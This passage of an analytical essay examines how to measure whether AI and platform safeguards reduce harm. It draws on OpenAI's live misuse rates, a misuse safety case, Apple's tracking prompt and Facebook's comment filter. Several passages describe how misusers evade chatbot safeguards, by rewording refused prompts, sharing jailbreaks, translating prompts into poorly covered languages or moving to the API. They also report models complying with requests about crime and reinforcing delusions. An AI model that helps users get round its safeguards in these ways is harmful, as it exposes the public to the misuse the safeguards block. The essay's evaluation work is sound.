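For the typical category, the live rate varied more while a single model was in use than it did from one model to the next, although OpenAI was adjusting the models' instructions during those periods. An ordinary fluctuation could therefore look like an effect of the update in a comparison of the weeks before and after 3 October.

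### Criticism and later measurements

Georgetown Law (2025) criticised OpenAI for not describing in detail how it identified problematic exchanges and for offering "single snapshots based on self-selected metrics". It called for consistent measurements over time. The criticism seems fair, especially because OpenAI had warned that its future figures might not be comparable with the ones in this update.

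Platformer questioned what OpenAI counts as a good answer. In one of the company's examples, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The model encourages human contact but then asks what makes talking to it feel easier or better. Platformer objected that this invites the user to compliment the chatbot and keep talking. If OpenAI's standard is wrong, a model can meet it more often without helping people more.

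OpenAI's later figures don't show whether the improvement lasted. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported gains of 16–52% on internal tests after further changes, but no live-traffic rate. Williams and colleagues report that, in live traffic, answers that encouraged emotional reliance rose from 12.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 32.1 with GPT-5.4, although the forecast from the replay was 10.6. Answers that reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs rose from 3.5 to 5.2, while unsafe answers about self-harm fell from 5.1 to 3.7. These models are different from the one in the October post, so the increases don't show that its gains disappeared, but they are a good reason to keep measuring after a release.

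Outsiders can run a rough version of the replay. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023–24, and 95% of their estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. That is far too imprecise to verify a 65% reduction in the live rate, but running two models on the same public prompts would still show which answers those prompts better.

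### Misuse rates from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues also published the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement of misuse. Two of their categories cover answers in which the model complied with requests about crime. The table gives the live rates per 100,000 answers.

| Model complied with a request about | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
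| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 | −63% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 | −55% |

These figures compare whole models, so they can't isolate the effect of any one safeguard. They could also have fallen because harmless use grew faster than criminal use. The replays help to check this. Multiplying the changes they show at each of the three releases gives a 66% fall for non-violent wrongdoing, close to the 63% in live traffic, which suggests that the models did become less compliant. For violent wrongdoing, the replays imply an 86% fall, so harder conversations may have offset some of the improvement in live traffic, although there were few cases and the replay may be inaccurate.

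The data leave out temporary chats, business accounts, the API (which lets other software use the model) and users who don't let OpenAI train on their conversations. People planning crimes may be especially likely to use the model in one of these ways. OpenAI also says the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, which excludes the most dangerous kinds of misuse.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one distillation case, none involved Fable or Mythos-class models. This doesn't show that those models' safeguards work, because Fable 5 was available for only about two of those nine months, and Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, which it says "aren't typical misuse". Cases selected this way can't be used to estimate a rate of misuse.

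Anthropic also accidentally left one group unprotected. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters didn't run on traffic from about 50,000 contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Comparing contractors directly with customers would reveal little, because people paid to test a model make unusual requests. But if the contractors continued the same work with the filters on, Anthropic could compare the change in their dangerous exchanges with the change among customers, who had the filters throughout.

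### From fewer bad answers to less harm

Even a perfectly measured fall in bad answers may not reduce harm by the same proportion. OpenAI counted every answer that did "not fully comply" with its guidelines, and some failures are much more harmful than others. Suppose 95 of 100 bad answers omit a helpline number and five encourage a delusion. An update that corrects 65 of the omissions reduces bad answers by 65% but leaves all five of the most dangerous answers.

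Harm also depends on what people do after reading an answer. Someone may ignore bad advice, or get it from another chatbot after ChatGPT refuses. Risk can also build up over many exchanges that each look acceptable, which is why OpenAI's 2026 changes gave the model notes on earlier conversations. To measure harm, researchers would need to follow users over time, for example by surveying volunteers about their wellbeing or linking their usage to health records with their consent. The study would need to be very large because only a small share of users show signs of crisis in a given week.

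*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to use a safeguard's performance to estimate the harm from misuse. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. This one concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

The developer pays skilled testers to get harmful requests past the safeguards and records how long they take. A separate team estimates how much time account bans would add. The results go into a model of risk:

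**R = a × D × ∫ p(t)·f(t) dt**

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The developer calculates R with the protected AI and with no AI at all, and the difference is the risk that the AI adds. Safeguards lower p(t) because people spend some of their time getting round them:

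**p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)**

Someone who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests, plus E(r) days to evade the safeguards. They reach the same chance of success as before, but later.

Suppose half of all attempts last 10 weeks and half last 30, and the safeguards stretch 10 weeks of AI help to 30.

| | Success after 10 weeks | Success after 30 weeks | Successes per 100 attempts |
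|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.5% | 1% | 0.75 |
| Unprotected AI | 2% | 6% | 4 |
| Protected AI | 0.5% | 2% | 1.25 |

The unprotected AI adds 3.25 successes per 100 attempts and the protected one adds 0.5, so the safeguards remove about 85% of the added risk. A widely shared jailbreak that reduced the evasion time to zero would restore all of that risk. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* therefore recommends tracking the risk throughout deployment, for example by paying people who report jailbreaks. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk took three months to cross the chosen limit after such a jailbreak appeared, so a developer that responds within one month would be in time.

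Researchers could check some of these inputs against real-world data. Logs show how many requests people make a day and how long detected misusers keep trying after a refusal. They are less reliable for estimating evasion time, because the people who evade safeguards fastest may never be detected. Flagged accounts and police cases give a minimum number of attempts. For common crimes such as fraud, victim surveys could help estimate the damage. There have been too few biological attacks to estimate their damage or chance of success from data, so both estimates would still depend on expert judgement and experiments.

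Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they accept that some of its assumptions are false, so they choose pessimistic values. Those values are sensible for deciding whether to release a model, but they can bias an estimate of how much a safeguard reduced risk. If the developer overstates the risk without safeguards by more than it overstates the remaining risk, the safeguard will look more effective than it is.

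Time-series methods could test the model's assumption that blocked users keep making the same requests in the same order, and the simulation's assumption that a new jailbreak doesn't attract more attempts. A developer could check both by comparing flagged accounts in the weeks before and after someone publishes a jailbreak, using the same detector throughout.

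## Unequal exposure to one release: Apple's tracking prompt and Facebook's comment filter

OpenAI's October update reached every ChatGPT user, but someone who only asked for recipes would hardly have noticed it. Such differences in exposure can partly replace a missing control group. If misuse falls most among the people a safeguard affects most, and barely changes among those it hardly affects, the safeguard is a more likely cause than a fad that was ending among all users. This approach is called an exposure design.

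An early example is a study of the US federal minimum wage, which rose in every state in April 1990. The economist David Card expected the rise to matter more in states where many teenagers earned less than the new minimum. His paper *Using Regional Variation in Wages to Measure the Effects of the Federal Minimum Wage* (Card, 1992) compared states on that basis. It found that the rise had increased teenagers' wages, and found no evidence that it had reduced their employment.

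Analysts usually estimate the effect with a regression that multiplies exposure by an indicator for the period after the release:

**Y_gt = a_g + c_t + β·(E_g × After_t) + ε_gt**

Y_gt is the misuse in group g in month t, and a_g is that group's usual level. c_t is the effect of anything that changes misuse equally in all groups that month, such as a holiday or a news story. E_g is the group's exposure, measured before the release, and After_t equals 0 before the release and 1 afterwards. β is the extra change in misuse in a fully exposed group compared with an unexposed one.

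The regression misses any effect of the safeguard that is the same in every group. If news of a filter deterred eight misusers in each group, c_t would absorb that reduction and β would not change.

### Apple's tracking prompt

On 26 April 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before reading an identifier that lets companies combine data about a person from different apps. Until then, apps could read it by default. By March 2022, only 17% of iPhone users had agreed. In *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (2023), Bian, Pagel and colleagues tested whether the change reduced fraud, since criminals use leaked or resold personal data to impersonate people and take over their accounts.

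Android phones didn't get the prompt, so areas with more iPhones were more exposed to the change. The researchers estimated each US zip code's iPhone share from location data on phones carried into shops and banks. The average share was 46%, and half of the zip codes had shares between 39% and 52%.

The main outcome was the number of complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, from January 2019 to June 2022, which was about five per 100,000 residents in a typical month. The researchers used a Poisson version of the regression above with a separate c_t for each county, so they compared zip codes in the same county and month. They repeated the analysis with two databases held by the FTC, splitting the complaints by whether the text contained words such as "fraud", "identity" or "data breach". The table shows the results, with approximate 95% intervals in brackets.

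| Complaints | Change for each extra 10 points of iPhone share |
|---|---|
| CFPB, all | −6.1% (−7.7 to −4.3) |
| CFPB, credit reporting | −5.5% (−8.5 to −2.5) |
| CFPB, debt collection | −5.7% (−9.1 to −2.5) |
| CFPB, mortgages | −2.8% (−6.7 to +1.3) |
| CFPB, student loans | +0.2% (−10.9 to +12.6) |
| FTC identity theft reports, with the words | −7.2% (−9.9 to −4.3) |
| FTC identity theft reports, without the words | 0.0% (−2.8 to +2.8) |
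| FTC's general complaints database, with the words | −2.7% (−3.8 to −1.5) |
| FTC's general complaints database, without the words | −0.4% (−1.3 to +0.4) |

Mortgage and student loan complaints seldom involve stolen data, so the prompt shouldn't have affected them. Bian and colleagues found no significant change in them and treat this as support for their explanation, but both intervals are wide enough to include a 6% fall. The FTC results are much better evidence because they are precise enough to show that complaints without the words changed less than complaints with them.

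### Whether the areas would have moved together

The design assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the prompt, complaints would have changed by the same percentage in areas with many iPhones as in areas with few. a_g removes constant differences between areas, so they don't need to be alike. But iPhone owners tend to be richer and better educated, and the pandemic and its relief payments may have changed fraud differently in richer and poorer places.

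Some evidence supports parallel trends. The areas didn't diverge significantly in the nine quarters before the prompt, and a gap opened within two months of it. The researchers also found no significant effect in placebo tests at the dates of two waves of relief payments, in April and December 2020. But the interval for the April test runs from about −4.5% to +1.2%, so it can't rule out an earlier divergence nearly as large as the main result.

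When the model allows different kinds of area to diverge after April 2021, the estimate falls from 6.1% to 4.4% with adjustments for age and sex, and to 3.4% with adjustments for income, education and unemployment. Both results remain statistically significant, but it seems that differences between richer and poorer areas could explain a good part of the original figure.

The estimate also grows to 7.9% with data through 2023 and 10.0% with data through 2024. Bian and colleagues interpret this as the effect strengthening over time. I'm less sure, because their averages imply that the complaint rate in 2024 was about three times that of the previous five years. If that surge was larger in areas with few iPhones for some unrelated reason, the estimated effect of the prompt would include the difference. The iPhone shares were also several years old by then, which would normally weaken an estimate.

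An earlier draft under the same title, by Bian, Pagel and Tang (2023), estimated that complaints fall by about 3% if 10% more people refuse tracking. The revised version also finds a fall, but its estimate is more than twice as large, at 6.5–7.3%.

Parallel trends alone wouldn't give β a simple meaning. *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna, 2021) shows that comparing more and less exposed groups requires the stronger assumption that the groups would have responded alike to the same exposure. If criminals mostly use tracking data against wealthy people, an extra iPhone would prevent more fraud in a rich area than in a poor one, and β would partly reflect differences in wealth. Data from before the release can't reveal this problem because no group had yet been treated.

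### Who complains, and whether fraud moved

Some victims are less likely to complain than others. Earlier research had found that residents of mostly Black zip codes were roughly half as likely to do so. When Bian and colleagues gave more weight to complaints from such areas, the estimated fall rose to 6.9%. The weighting corrects for lasting differences in who complains, but not for changes in reporting after April 2021. About half of the complaints concerned the three big credit bureaus. Leaving those out reduced the estimate to 4.1%, so the result doesn't depend entirely on a change in how people complain about credit reports.

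Displacement is harder to rule out. Suppose that half of all people have iPhones, and that iPhone and Android users each file 100 complaints per million people. The prompt then makes criminals switch some of their targets from iPhone users to Android users, so iPhone users file 88 and Android users 112. Total fraud hasn't changed, but an area with 60% iPhones now has 97.6 complaints per million and an area with 40% has 102.4. In the regression, each extra 10 points of iPhone share would appear to cut complaints by 2.4%. Scaling that up to the national iPhone share would suggest that the prompt had cut total fraud by about 11%.

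More generally, a large effect of one kind of exposure doesn't show what a policy does overall, because the effects of other kinds of exposure may cancel it (Auerbach, Auerbach and Tabord-Meehan, 2024, *Exposure effects are not automatically useful for policymaking*).

Bian and colleagues argue against displacement within zip codes by noting that the effect was strongest where iPhones were most common. But in the example above, complaints also fall most in those areas. Movement of fraud between areas is a more worrying possibility, because online criminals can choose victims anywhere in the country, and this test can't detect it.

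They also studied a change in the opposite direction, Congress's 2017 repeal of privacy rules that would have required internet providers to get consent before sharing sensitive data. Complaints then rose by about 4% more for each standard deviation of exposure to providers that collect a lot of data. Fraud moving between types of phone can't explain this difference. But the rules had never taken effect, and the researchers judged the providers' practices from app privacy labels that Apple introduced only in December 2020, which may poorly reflect what the providers were doing in 2017.

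The study multiplies the effect per point of iPhone share by the national share to estimate that the prompt prevented about $274 million in reported losses a year. As with any scaled-up β, the weakness of this estimate is that it assumes an area without iPhones would have seen no change. Applied to the CFPB complaints, the same method implies that the prompt cut them by a quarter in the average area, which seems like a lot for one privacy setting. The evidence that data-related complaints fell more where iPhones were common is fairly good, but the evidence on total fraud is much weaker.

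### Facebook's comment filter

Exposure can also differ between two nearly identical pieces of content. Many moderation systems score each comment on how likely it is to break the rules, and act if the score passes a threshold. A method called regression discontinuity compares comments just above the threshold with those just below it. These comments should be very similar, so if the people who posted them behave differently afterwards, the moderation is the likely reason.

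Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, applied it to Facebook's classifier for threats and incitement to violence. Their data covered 412 million public comments by 1.3 million US adults from June to August 2022. Above one score threshold, Facebook hides a comment from anyone who hasn't chosen to see all comments. Above a higher threshold, it deletes the comment, warns the author, and suspends them for one day if they have a recent violation.

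The score doesn't settle every case. Facebook may delete a low-scoring comment after a user reports it, and other systems can protect a high-scoring one. The researchers therefore used a "fuzzy" version of the method:

**effect of a deletion = jump in the outcome at the threshold ÷ jump in the chance of deletion at the threshold**

If authors just above the threshold go on to have 0.06 fewer violations each than those just below it, and their comments are 50 percentage points more likely to be deleted, the effect is −0.06 ÷ 0.5, or −0.12 violations per deletion.

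For each user, the researchers took the first comment that scored within five percentage points of a threshold, and gave more weight to comments that scored closer to it. They then counted the user's later comments and posts, and how many times Facebook hid or deleted one. They made the same counts for the rest of the discussion thread. The table shows the effects of deletion, with 95% intervals in brackets.

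| Who, and for how long | Later items hidden or deleted | All later comments |
|---|---|---|
| First offenders, 7 days | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) |
| First offenders, 28 days | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) | −2.0 (−10.1 to +6.1) |
| Repeat offenders, 7 days | −0.11 (−0.19 to −0.03) | −3.4 (−8.4 to +1.6) |
| Repeat offenders, 28 days | −0.28 (−0.48 to −0.07) | −9.8 (−42.0 to +22.3) |
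| Threads with up to 20 earlier comments | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) |
| Longer threads | +2.3 (−3.0 to +7.6) | +43 (−83 to +169) |

First offenders just below the threshold averaged 0.23 violations and 13 comments in the following week. Deletion therefore roughly halved their violations but also cut their commenting by about a third, so violations per comment fell by only about a quarter. In short threads, other people's violations fell too, perhaps because nobody was replying to a threat. Hiding a comment had no significant effect on any of these outcomes.

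Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that people return to commenting but continue to break the rules less often, but the data support this only weakly. The four-week count includes the first week, which accounts for about 60% of the reduction in violations, although the longer periods cover fewer users. The interval around the 28-day estimate for comments is too wide to show that commenting recovered. The study also measures violations by Facebook's own enforcement, so a user who learned to phrase threats less recognisably would seem to have improved.

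### Why the estimate is local

These results apply only to comments that score close to the threshold. They provide little evidence about the most explicit threats, because there is no similar group of such comments that Facebook usually leaves up. They also compare deletion with hiding, since Facebook already hides comments just below the deletion threshold. The results exclude people who never post a threat because they know Facebook has a filter. The method is well suited to deciding whether to move a threshold slightly, but it can't measure how much violent content the whole filter prevents.

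The comparison also fails if users can manipulate their comments' scores. Facebook users don't see these scores, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found no unusual cluster of comments just below either threshold. Users whose comments fell just above or just below a threshold had also behaved similarly beforehand. The comparison is harder to make for AI chatbots because users can reword a refused prompt.

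Suppose 1,000 users write prompts that score just above a chatbot's refusal threshold and another 1,000 write prompts that score just below it. Each group includes 300 determined misusers, 80% of whom will misuse the chatbot again next month, and 700 other users, 10% of whom will. Being refused does not change these rates, but the 300 determined misusers who are refused reword their prompts until they score just below the threshold. If the analyst uses each person's latest prompt, 700 users are now above the threshold, with a later misuse rate of 10%, and 1,300 are below it, with a rate of 42%. Refusals therefore appear to reduce misuse substantially, even though they had no effect on it.

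The uneven numbers, 1,300 against 700, would be a sign of the problem. Using only each person's first borderline prompt would largely avoid it, unless that person had already practised on another account.

### A worked example for an AI safeguard

A company could measure each account's exposure to an AI safeguard by how much the account used the restricted function beforehand. Suppose an image generator stops editing photos of real people on 1 March. The company splits its accounts by past use into two groups of equal size. Before the change, photo editing made up 60% of requests in the heavy group and 10% in the light group. The table shows abusive images per 10,000 accounts a month, counted with the same detector throughout.

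| Group | Exposure | Before | After | Change | Estimated counterfactual | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 0.6 | 100 | 80 | −20 | 110 | −30 |
| Light users | 0.1 | 40 | 45 | +5 | 50 | −5 |

The heavy group's count changed by 25 less than the light group's, and the difference in exposure is 0.5, so β is −25 ÷ 0.5, or −50. Multiplying β by each group's exposure gives effects of −30 and −5. Without the safeguard, both counts would have risen by 10. A simple before-and-after comparison would have understated the benefit for heavy users and made the safeguard look harmful to light users.

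Dividing by the difference in exposure is valid only under extra conditions. *Fuzzy Differences-in-Differences* (2015) shows that when treatment increases in both groups, the newly treated people must respond equally in each. Heavy misusers may respond differently from everyone else because they have more reason to look for workarounds and more practice at finding them.

Suppose that by May, the heavy group has found enough workarounds to shrink the true effect on its misuse from −30 to −10, while the effect on the light group is still −5. The difference between the groups is now −5, so β is −10 and the estimated effects are −6 and −1. The company would conclude that the safeguard prevents less than half the misuse it actually prevents. If workarounds eliminated the effect on the heavy group, β would become positive, and the safeguard would appear to increase misuse even though it still prevented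 some among light users.

Regression to the mean would bias the estimate the other way. If the company sorted accounts by their use in February, the heavy group would include many people whose heavy use was brief. Suppose these people made 16 of the group's 100 abusive images during that brief period, and those 16 would have disappeared anyway. The counterfactual would then be 94 instead of 110, and the true effect on heavy users would be −14, less than half the estimate.

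Following the groups for longer helps reveal adaptation but not regression to the mean, because a temporary spike in activity doesn't come back. The company could instead sort accounts by their autumn use and take January and February as the "before" period, when most temporary spikes would have faded. It could also run a placebo test at an earlier date.

Language coverage might be a better measure of exposure. If a new classifier recognises abuse well in English but poorly in Finnish, English speakers are more exposed, and the company hasn't selected them for their recent behaviour. Misusers could start translating their prompts into Finnish, which would exaggerate the effect just as fraud moving to Android users would. The company can limit this by keeping each account in the language group it belonged to before the release, though people who open new accounts would still be counted in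 the wrong group. A scandal or police operation in one country could also change misuse in only one language.

The company could also compare customers by access route if, for example, the filter covers the app but not the API. The two groups would differ greatly in their exposure to the filter, but also in other ways. Businesses that build software on an API may have little in common with people chatting on their phones, so the company would need a long record of misuse rising and falling together in the two groups. Skilled misusers are also the most likely to switch to the API, and linking accounts by payment details would identify only some of those who do.
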